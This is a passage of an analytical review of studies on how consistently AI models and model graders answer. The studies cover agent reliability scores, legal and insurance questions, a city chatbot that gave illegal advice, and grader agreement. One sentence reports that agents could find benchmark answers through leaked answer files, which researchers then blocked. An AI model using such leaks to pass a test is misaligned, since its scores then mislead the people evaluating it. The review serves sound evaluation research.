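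An earlier preprint used a formula with a serious flaw. It divided the variance of the outcomes by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. For outcomes that are either success or failure, p(1 − p) is also the variance itself, so the division removes all information about p. The preprint also used a version of the variance meant for small samples, which is larger by a factor of 5/4 with five runs. Every mixed task therefore came out at −0.25, and the calculation raised negative scores to zero:

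| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint score was thus the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Princeton credits four readers with spotting the mistake and attributes it to the small-sample version of the variance. This explanation is incomplete, because using the ordinary variance with the old divisor would also have given every task with mixed results a score of zero. The new formula works because it divides by 0.25, the largest possible variance across all success rates.

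With only five runs, an agent whose outcomes were coin tosses would get a corrected score of 0.2 on average, because some tasks would come out four to one or unanimous by luck. The score also depends on accuracy, although the paper presents its measures as independent of accuracy. An agent with an accuracy of A can't score below (2A − 1)², which is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%.

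The tracker's figures fit this expectation. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, have consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent with 50% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistent failure on hard tasks could also explain some of this pattern. A consistency score is hard to interpret without the agent's accuracy.

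With five runs per task, even one of the better scores, 0.85, means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed outcomes. At 0.55, the share is between 47% and 70%.

### Reliability and accuracy over time

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The Princeton group reports that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. While preparing these results, the group also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through copies of the answer file on public websites.

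The comparison depends on how reliability is scored. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety kept separate so that the average doesn't hide rare but serious harm. The tracker's top and bottom agents differ by 58 points in accuracy but by only 0.18 in reliability (0.87 against 0.69). Robustness accounts for less than 0.01 of that difference, since even the weakest agent scores 0.92 on it. That leaves too little room for robustness to rise as fast as accuracy.

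About 0.14 of the 0.18 comes from predictability, and higher accuracy inflates that part even if the agent is no better at recognizing its own limits. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reports 90% confidence after every task therefore scores 0.43 if it is right 30% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time.

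The claim of a lag is therefore more convincing for the individual measures than for the overall score. The best evidence comes from how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75 on this measure, where guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at telling which tasks they got wrong. Someone who wants to review only the doubtful cases therefore can't rely on the agent to identify them.

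## Measurements of commercial services in professional work

Most people who use AI at work rely on a model that runs on another company's servers. That company chooses the hardware and software and can change either without telling anyone. Researchers who test such a service measure what customers get, including any effects of real traffic and unannounced updates. But they can't see the weights or the other requests in the batch, and often don't know the exact version, so they can rarely explain what they find. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that three leading models gave different answers to the same question at temperature zero, but could only list possible causes, such as rounding or differences between servers.

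### The same customer feedback, analysed ten times

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) tested whether models answer consistently when the records stay the same, using the kind of question a support manager might ask each month, such as what customers complain about most. The researchers gave eight models from mid-2026 the same 100 customer-support records and three fixed requests: the top five reasons for feedback, the top three pain points, and the top feature requests. Each model answered each request ten times. The researchers used each provider's default sampling settings, so random sampling probably caused some of the variation.

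Each answer was a list of themes, with a count of records for each. To compare two lists, Bagal and colleagues turned the theme names into vectors and paired names with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, using each name only once. If the lists have K₁ and K₂ themes and M of them match,

theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

If two lists of five themes have three themes in common, their churn is 0.4. The table gives averages over pairs of runs and the three requests. The last column gives the average difference between a matched theme's two counts, as a share of the larger count.

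| Model | Valid answers out of 30 | Theme churn | Difference in counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 | 12% |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 | 25% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 | 13% |

Even for Fable 5, two runs shared only about two themes in five. A second set of Fable runs on the same records, made one at a time, gave a churn of 0.552. This differs from the first set's churn by more than the gap between Fable and Opus, so the ranking of the closest models is unreliable.

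Fable's churn rose to 0.623 with 1,000 records and 0.726 with 5,000, although the last figure comes from only three valid runs per request. With 1,000 records, 24 of the 135 pairs of runs had no matching theme.

Some of this churn may come from different names for the same theme. The comparison used only theme names, so "login failures" and "trouble signing in" might count as different themes. When Bagal and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.76, Fable's churn on 100 records fell from 0.552 to 0.357. When they raised it to 0.90, churn rose to 0.812. The paper reports no human check of the pairings, so the true amount of change is uncertain, but the measured churn was substantial even at the loosest threshold.

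Asking for a short list probably makes the output change more between runs. If the fifth and sixth most common complaints have almost the same count, a slightly different grouping of the records can change which one makes a five-item list. Two different lists can also both be reasonable, since one run might group complaints by product and another by cause. Bagal and colleagues measured only stability and make no claim about which lists were better.

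### Fixing the categories in advance

Bagal and colleagues also tested a production system that had already sorted the records into stored themes, which its model looked up instead of creating new ones. With Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, this system had a churn of 0.104, compared with 0.765 when Opus read all the records in one call. Splitting the records into ten batches and merging the results gave 0.841. The prompt for the one-call and batch designs asked for standard labels and fixed tie-breaking rules, but these instructions did not prevent high churn.

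Counts for matched themes never differed between runs of the production system, as expected, because the model was looking up stored data. The difficult judgments came earlier, when the system sorted the records into categories, and the experiment didn't repeat that step. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the categories could bring instability back. A manager who uses such a system gets a repeatable report but can't tell from it whether sorting the records again would have produced different priorities.

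### Whether the time of day matters

Some users suspect that chatbots get worse at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested this with a fixed version of GPT-4o from August 2024. They sent it the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, at a temperature of 1. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1.

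Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into repeating waves of different lengths. Six waves, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days, were significant in their test. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to these waves, which together moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough.

None of the six waves had a period of 24 hours. The researchers explain that a daily rhythm that changes over the week would instead produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. They found waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours, and attribute the difference between 28 and 30.9 hours to the limited resolution of their analysis.

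They suggest the cause is server load. A provider might save computing power at busy times by shortening prompts or switching to a compressed copy of the model, either of which could lower the quality of answers. They did not test this explanation. They propose repeating the experiment on a local model that no one else is using.

Chance could explain most of the result. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260² / 10, or about 0.0068, even if the service never changed. The actual variance, calculated from the paper's figures, was about 0.0069. If real cycles had contributed a fifth of the total variance, the total should have been about 0.0085.

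The significance test also had a 5% false-alarm rate at each of about 87 frequencies. About four would be expected to pass by chance, so it is not very surprising that six did. A better test would collect new data and check only those six frequencies. The study is weak evidence that a fixed model gets better and worse at regular intervals.

### Legal questions with two possible winners

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their test from 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the cases. Three models from 2024 then answered each question 20 times at temperature zero, reasoning step by step before naming the winner.

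| Model | Questions with both outcomes | Chance that two runs disagree | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% |

The ranges in the third column follow from the second. Two randomly chosen runs disagree 10% of the time if a question's answers split 19 to 1, and 53% of the time if the answers split 10 to 10. A lawyer who asked GPT-4o twice would have seen a contradiction less than 43% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

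Claude's answers were far more stable than GPT-4o's, but the two models agreed with the courts about equally often. The cases had divided the judges, so high accuracy was unlikely. Still, the comparison gives no reason to trust a legal answer more because it is repeatable.

Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models. Independent instability across the models would have produced about 11 or 12 such questions, so difficult cases account for some of the overlap. Most of the instability was specific to individual models, and a lawyer can't easily predict it from the question.

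A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. A lawyer who read only one answer from a pair would have found no mistake to suggest that the model had also picked the other side.

Different answers to the same legal question aren't necessarily a fault. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, points out that several answers may be viable if the law allows more than one approach. It also raises the question of who would decide which is best, since human lawyers might disagree too. But a client whose case depends on the answer still has reason to care that running the model again might have produced an answer for the other side.

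### Nine ways to ask about insurance cover

Some judges have begun consulting chatbots about the meaning of words. In a case about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, US federal judge Kevin Newsom described asking language models for the word's ordinary meaning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much such answers depend on the form of the question in *Prompting from the bench*. They asked 15 models about each of 138 insurance scenarios in nine ways. In one version, they asked whether a customer was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the options, added "not", or asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered.

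The models gave the same judgment across all nine forms of the question in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Fourteen of the models were open, and most of those were small. GPT-4, the only closed commercial model, gave the same judgment every time on five scenarios. On another 120, seven or eight of its nine answers agreed, so its inconsistency often came from only one or two forms of the question.

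Some of those forms are hard to answer even for people. One asks whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered, so the model has to answer "yes" to say that the customer is covered. A model could interpret the policy consistently and still get the negation wrong. The models also had to give their judgment in the first word, so they couldn't reason before answering. But the awkward forms don't fully explain the inconsistency, because judgments were unanimous in only 33% of cases even when the researchers left out the four forms that most often produced a minority answer.

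Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could try several forms of a prompt and submit only the one that gives a favourable answer. The judge would not know about the others. The court could reduce this risk by requiring parties to submit every prompt they tried, although such a rule would be hard to enforce.

The researchers also compared the models with an earlier survey of ordinary English speakers. With the form of question that worked best for GPT-4, its probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, using a cut-off that the researchers chose from the survey results. Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61%. The survey didn't measure how consistent people would be across all nine forms of the question, so it can't show whether the models were less consistent than people.

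### The New York City chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (March 2024) reported that it was giving illegal advice. The bot had correctly told a reporter at least once that landlords must accept housing vouchers. But when ten of The Markup's staff asked it the same question, it told all of them that landlords did not have to. Having a colleague repeat the question would therefore have made the mistake look more credible.

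A tenant lawyer posted an answer that New York City's chatbot gave to a question about withholding rent. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters asked the same question twice in the same words and got two answers drastically different from his. They suspected that the city was changing the bot. Quartz also asked about tenants on rental assistance and got the correct answer, the opposite of the one The Markup had reported. Nobody outside the project could tell whether this was a correction or ordinary variation.

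At a hearing in October 2024, a New York City Council member asked what accuracy tests had preceded the launch of the city's small business chatbot. The official answering for the city said he would have to ask his team (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot*, 2024).

New York City staff improved some of the chatbot's answers, added warnings, and seem to have restricted which questions it would take. They removed it in February 2026, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Outsiders can no longer ask it the original questions again, so they must rely on saved answers.

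### What one stored answer can establish

A saved question and answer can prove what advice a service gave someone, and a lawyer can then check that advice against the law. For a business owner who followed a wrong answer, the advice they received may matter most, whatever answers other people received.

The answer says very little about how often the service would have repeated it. Suppose that runs are independent and the service doesn't change. If n runs all give the same answer, the share of runs that would give a different one could still be as high as

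1 − 0.05^(1/n)

before such an agreement becomes less than 5% likely:

| Identical answers | Highest plausible rate of other answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Under these assumptions, the New York chatbot could have given a quarter of users the right answer and still misled all ten members of staff, and a single stored answer is consistent with almost any error rate.

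An auditor can learn more by running the question again, but only if the service kept enough information. Bagal and colleagues saved details of the model, the prompt, the records and every attempt, including failed ones. Even with such a log, a rerun tests only the current service. If 20 new answers agree with each other but contradict the stored one, the provider has probably changed something, or the original answer was rare. If the new answers are mixed, the stored one may have been due to chance.

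The explanation given with the answer doesn't settle this, because a model can argue just as soundly for the opposite result. A single answer also can't prove unequal treatment. Someone who suspects that a system refused her application because of her name would need to run the application many times with her name and many times with another, and show that the refusal rates differ by more than chance would explain.

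## Studies of human reviewers and of models used as graders

A person who reviews an AI model's work usually sees one output for each task. For example, an editor checks one summary of a report and doesn't see the summaries that other runs would have produced. If the model makes a serious error in 10% of runs, even a reviewer who never misses an error will find nothing seriously wrong 90% of the time.

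### How many outputs a reviewer would have to read

If a model errs in a share p of its runs, the chance of at least one error in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts at a reworded question:

| Error rate | One output looks fine | Three outputs all look fine | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 29 |
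| 1% | 99% | 97% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of an error. If the model always fails on the same tenth of tasks, three outputs for one task will all look fine 90% of the time, and reading 29 doesn't change that.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half of them would need 59 outputs instead of 29.

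Comparing outputs can help even when the reviewer doesn't know the right answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, two independent runs disagree 18% of the time, and when they disagree, one of them must be wrong. The reviewer still has to work out which one, so how much a second output helps depends on how people respond to the disagreement.

### Showing people answers that conflict

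In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) had 252 people each read one, two or three passages that answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" The researchers generated the passages with GPT-3.5 and edited them so that some named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others named Germany. A participant who read two passages might therefore see two correct answers, two wrong ones or one of each. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability.

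Conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI but raised their comprehension scores. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three. Two of the three comprehension questions were about supporting details, so the higher scores suggest that people read more closely, but not necessarily that they were better at deciding which country was correct.

Lee and colleagues also estimated how the results would change with the AI's accuracy. For a more accurate model, showing two passages hurt people's opinion of it less, which makes sense because the passages would conflict less often. The comprehension benefit grew, which is harder to explain if conflict makes people read carefully. Part of the benefit may come from reading the same correct information twice in different words. However, three passages lowered comprehension, perhaps because there was too much to read.

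The experiment used only one question, and each of its 14 combinations of passages had about 18 readers. If the result for three passages holds more widely, people can't make much use of the 29 outputs that the arithmetic requires. Software could compare the outputs and show the reviewer only two that disagree, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied contradictions within a single answer. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants took contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable and looked for sources to check the details.

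The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model named Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources. Each participant saw answers of every kind.

| What came with the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Rose | Rose |
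| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |
| An explanation that contradicted itself | No comparison | Fell |

Both columns matter, because a warning that makes people reject everything isn't an improvement. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. A user accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and gives the opposite answer whenever she rejects one. She is then right on 76% of the questions. A warning that lowered both acceptance rates by 20 points would reduce this to 60%. A warning that lowered only her acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points would raise it to 78%.

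By this standard, sources helped people judge answers. The evidence on contradictions is weaker. Kim and colleagues studied contradictions that occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and people may have had other reasons to doubt those three. The comparison also can't show whether people would have rejected right answers whose explanations contained contradictions.

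In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. According to Kim and colleagues, this smaller study also found that contradictions could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

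Together, these studies suggest that seeing inconsistent answers makes people more careful as well as less trusting. They don't show how many correct answers people would reject as a result.

### Reviewers who see a model's findings

A second model can also draw a reviewer's attention to possible errors. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anoki, a company that generates 15-second video ads from product listings. The generated scenes often get the product wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 ads on a page that listed the problems other AI models had found. They had to accept or reject each finding, and accepting one copied it into their review. Two reviewers later checked 60 of these ads with the findings hidden.

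On those 60 ads, the majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were visible. When the findings were hidden, the two later reviewers marked it wrong in 26% of scenes on average. The difference matters because, under the company's rules, one scene with a wrong product is enough to reject an ad. Based on the majority's marks with the findings visible, this rule alone would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads.

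Agarwaal and colleagues tested the model that checked the product on 120 scenes from ads outside the main round. People had labelled these scenes without seeing the model's output. Of the scenes the model flagged, 46% had a defect (a precision of 0.46). In the main round, reviewers accepted 75% of the model's product findings. They may have trusted the model too much, or defects may have been more common in the main round, which would have raised the model's precision.

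Going by the paper's figures, the model flagged about 56 of the 120 labelled scenes, including about 26 of the 29 with defects. It therefore also flagged about a third of the clean ones. In the main round, it flagged 70% of all scenes. If it caught the same share of defects there, two simple explanations for the higher figure have very different implications:

| | The model flagged the same share of clean scenes as before | Defects were as common as before |
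|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a defect | 65% | 24% |
| Flags that were right | 84% | 31% |

If 65% of scenes had a defect, the reviewers without findings missed most of them. If only 24% did, the reviewers with findings marked more than twice as many scenes as they should have. Agarwaal and colleagues think the main round probably had more defects than the labelled scenes, but they acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the extra marks were right, because nobody labelled the main round's ads independently.

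The reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about pronunciation. They voted to accept findings of garbled product text 90% of the time, compared with 61% for findings about a product's shape, colour or markings.

Differences between reviewers also make the effect of the findings hard to isolate. The 58% figure comes from majority decisions by up to three people per ad, while the 26% figure is an average of two people, one of whom marked 19% of scenes and the other, by implication, about 33%. A stricter pair might have narrowed the gap between the two figures.

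One of the two reviewers had reviewed the same ads two weeks earlier with the findings shown, and marked 57% of scenes then, compared with 19% when the findings were hidden. This comparison removes differences between people, but it covers only one person, who always saw the findings first. The reviewer also sped up during the hidden reviews, from a median of 4.4 minutes per ad over the first 20 ads to 1.5 minutes over the last 20, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% to 12%. Fatigue can't explain the whole gap, because even in the first 20 ads the reviewer marked 25% of scenes with the findings hidden, compared with 61% when they were visible.

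The study also has no measure of how much this reviewer's marks vary under the same conditions, because the reviewer never repeated a review that way. A better experiment would randomize whether each reviewer sees the findings for each ad. It would also need independent labels to check whether the extra marks were correct.

### How often a model grader changes its score

Many developers leave some of the reviewing to a model grader, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The grader's score for the same output can change between runs.

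Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had each of 12 graders score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The steadiest graders matched their own most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40–50% of the time. If a response gets its most frequent score in 75% of runs, two randomly chosen scores for it differ between 38% and 44% of the time.

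The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Each prompt came with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale from 1 to 5, a grader based on Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 42.5%. On a scale from 1 to 10, the share of ties fell to 27.1%. Ties can make a grader look consistent even if it isn't useful, since a grader that gives every response a 4 never changes its score but can't show which response is better.

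To get repeatable scores with fewer ties, Girrbach and colleagues suggest using the grader's probabilities to calculate an average score:

average score = Σ (score × probability of that score)

If a grader gives a 4 a probability of 55% and a 5 a probability of 45%, the average is 4.45. A small change in wording might swap the two probabilities. The greedy score, which is the most probable one, would then jump from 4 to 5, while the average would rise only to 4.55. In tests of whether graders could pick the better of two responses, averaging generally matched or beat ordinary scores from 1 to 10, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy.

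### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the outputs. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If p_o is the observed share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share expected if each kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the following example, two graders each rate 100 outputs, and they agree on 90 of them in both cases:

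| | Half pass | Nearly all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the output | 45 | 90 |
| Only grader A passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader B passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both graders fail it | 45 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

If two graders each pass 95 of 100 outputs, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, which leaves little room to do better than chance. If the graders never fail the same output, kappa is low. That result is informative, but it depends on only the ten outputs that one grader failed and the other passed, and a few different ratings could change it considerably. If one grader passed everything, kappa would be zero however many outputs the other failed. Researchers should therefore report the counts as well as kappa.

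In the video study, Agarwaal and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, of 0.61 for whether the product was wrong but only 0.11 for whether a caption was badly placed. Only 7% of captions were marked as badly placed by a majority of raters, which may explain part of the low figure.

A low kappa can also come from a change in the test itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, used a model to sort reviews of scientific papers into four categories according to how analytical they seemed. An early check of the grader's stability gave a kappa of 0.09, which suggests that its labels were close to arbitrary. The researchers later traced this figure to a revision of the grader's prompt. They then kept the prompt fixed and compared ratings of up to 85 reviews:

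| Ratings compared | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run twice | 84% | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 71% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0.14 |

The grader's grades agreed less with those of a later version of the same model than with those of another company's model. Someone who uses a model grader to track quality over time could therefore mistake the effect of a grader update for a change in the outputs. The table also gives little evidence of how repeatable the study's main results are, because those came from Sonnet 4.6 and the repeated runs used Sonnet 3.7.

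### Consistent graders that are wrong

A grader can give the same wrong score every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small open models with nine human annotators. The annotators and the models scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
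| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent model was further from the human scores. Its correlation with them was 0.275, so its scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in human scores. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove the average overscoring but leave the correlation unchanged. On mathematics answers, the correlation was 0.026, so the two sets of scores were almost unrelated. Nearly all of the grader's error is bias, in the sense used earlier for long tasks, so averaging repeated scores won't reduce it.

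These results may not apply to stronger graders. The answers came from GPT-2, a very small and old model, and the graders had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper doesn't report the temperature, and a difference in temperature could explain why these graders repeated their scores more often than those tested by Girrbach and colleagues. The annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' poor results.

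Comparing a model grader with people is harder when the people disagree. *AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) evaluated a commercial system that writes social-media posts. A model grader scored each output three times from 1 to 5. Agreement among its repeated scores was between 0.71 and 0.82 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement between two human reviewers, on the same measure, was 0 for both of the main criteria for new posts.

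This doesn't show that the model is the better judge. The researchers, who work for the company that develops the system, used the scores to test four changes to the information the system received. After a third reviewer had settled the main disputes, the human scores agreed with the model's on the direction of the effect for only one of the four. Most of the effects were small enough to be noise, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either set of scores was wrong.

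A human kappa of exactly 0 could mean that one reviewer gave every post the same score, but the paper doesn't report the distribution of ratings. The reviewers' scores differed by at least two points in 129 cases, so they had real disagreements. Some posts may have more than one defensible rating.

A grader may also respond to something other than the quality it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues found that the grading model rated AI-written reviews of scientific papers at 3.50 out of 5 for reasoning, compared with 2.86 for human ones. Differences in length and in where the reviews came from explained about 74% of the gap. The grader hadn't seen the papers, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true. Its ratings of nine separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, and a single factor explained 65% of their variation.

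### Graders with narrow criteria

Model graders do better when the question is specific. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Experts wrote up to five criteria for each question, such as whether the answer defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. GPT-5.4 then decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers repeated these decisions three times at a temperature of 0.1, and the scores for answer correctness varied little. On the easier version of the test, the highest-ranked assistant met between 95.1% and 95.5% of the criteria.

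A human reviewer checked 50 of the grader's decisions and agreed with all of them. About half came from a group in which the grader had marked an answer as failing or contradicted itself, so the check was more demanding than one using a purely random sample. In two of the 50 cases, the grader's three runs had disagreed, and the researchers happened to draw a run that matched the human's decision. If they had drawn the other decision both times, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

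This is encouraging, but 15 of the 50 decisions were about whether an answer had a suitable tone, and nearly every answer did. As the kappa example showed, high agreement is easy to reach when one rating is so common. The check also relied on one person. If that person saw the grader's decision first, it may have influenced them, as the findings on the screen may have influenced the video reviewers.

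Specific criteria also shift some of the difficult judgments to the people who write the criteria. On one question, the grader failed answers in 45 of 48 decisions because the criterion required a clear "no" and most assistants wrote something like "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. The grader can apply such a criterion consistently even if another expert would have written a different one.

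### Comparing the two kinds of study

User studies measure how people react to an output, which is what matters most to someone who relies on human review. But these studies cover few tasks. Lee and colleagues' study had 252 participants but only one question, and the result on self-contradicting explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment depends on three answers. Many participants also had little at stake, unlike a doctor or lawyer, who would also have professional knowledge and could check the answer elsewhere.

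Studies of models used as graders are much larger than studies of human reviewers. Girrbach and colleagues collected over a million scores on each scale, enough to compare many models and kinds of response. Such studies can show how consistent a grader is, but not whether a person would be equally consistent or notice the same errors. Comparing a grader's scores with human ratings helps only if those ratings are reliable, as the AEGIX PULSE study illustrates.

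None of these experiments had the same people rate the same outputs twice under the same conditions. Researchers could easily do this by mixing some repeated outputs into an ordinary review session. Until they do, it is hard to say whether a model grader that changes one score in four is less consistent than the person it replaces.

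## Studies of how a correct answer gets defined

A flip rate compares a model's answers with each other, so researchers can measure it without knowing which answer is right. An error rate needs a target. Usually this is a gold label, the single answer that scorers treat as correct. Someone has to produce that label, and graders often disagree about what it should be:

| Why graders disagree | Example | What would settle it |
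|---|---|---|
| A grader lacks knowledge | A reviewer without medical training can't tell whether an X-ray shows fluid | A specialist or another test |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Graders must say whether a summary is "short", and nobody has said how short | A word limit |
| Informed graders disagree on principle | Two experienced moderators differ on whether a joke about religion is acceptable | A decision by someone with authority, or a scoring system that accepts both answers |

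Only a grader who lacks knowledge has made a factual mistake. In the other two cases, a model can give a defensible answer in every run and still be scored as systematically wrong. All three cases look the same in the ratings, because each appears as a minority vote.

### Standards that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced developers set up automatic checks on a model's output. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The developers used EvalGen, a tool that the researchers had built:

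1. GPT-4 reads the task's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit.
2. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, as computer code or as a prompt for a model grader.
3. The developer meanwhile gives some outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these grades. A good check fails most of the outputs the developer disliked and few of the ones the developer liked.

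Five of the nine developers changed their standards as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Sometimes they wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. Two developers wanted the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was unsure how to treat hashtags.

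The grades didn't always reflect what a developer thought. One developer twice gave a failing grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Two others wrote the same criterion, that the output should contain no entities with hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" and the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and therefore suited only the second developer.

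Criteria drift can look like a change in the model. Suppose a developer grades 50 outputs by the strict proper-noun rule and passes 30, then relaxes the rule and passes 40 of the next 50. The pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, although the model is the same. The developer has to regrade the first 50 by the relaxed rule to find out whether the later outputs are better.

Developers are more likely to have to change their grading criteria when they replace the model, because the new model may make mistakes that the old one never made and that the criteria may not cover. Shankar and colleagues argue that any change to the model or the prompt can cause the criteria to drift, so developers may have to rethink them and grade again. To compare the two models fairly, they would also need to apply the new criteria to the old model's outputs.

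Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before they judge outputs. Their nine sessions of up to 40 minutes show that this happens, but not how common it is. They also didn't measure how often the developers would have changed a grade through ordinary inconsistency. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since the developers were adapting them to the outputs, but testing that would take a longer study.

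### Better criteria or criteria fitted to the examples

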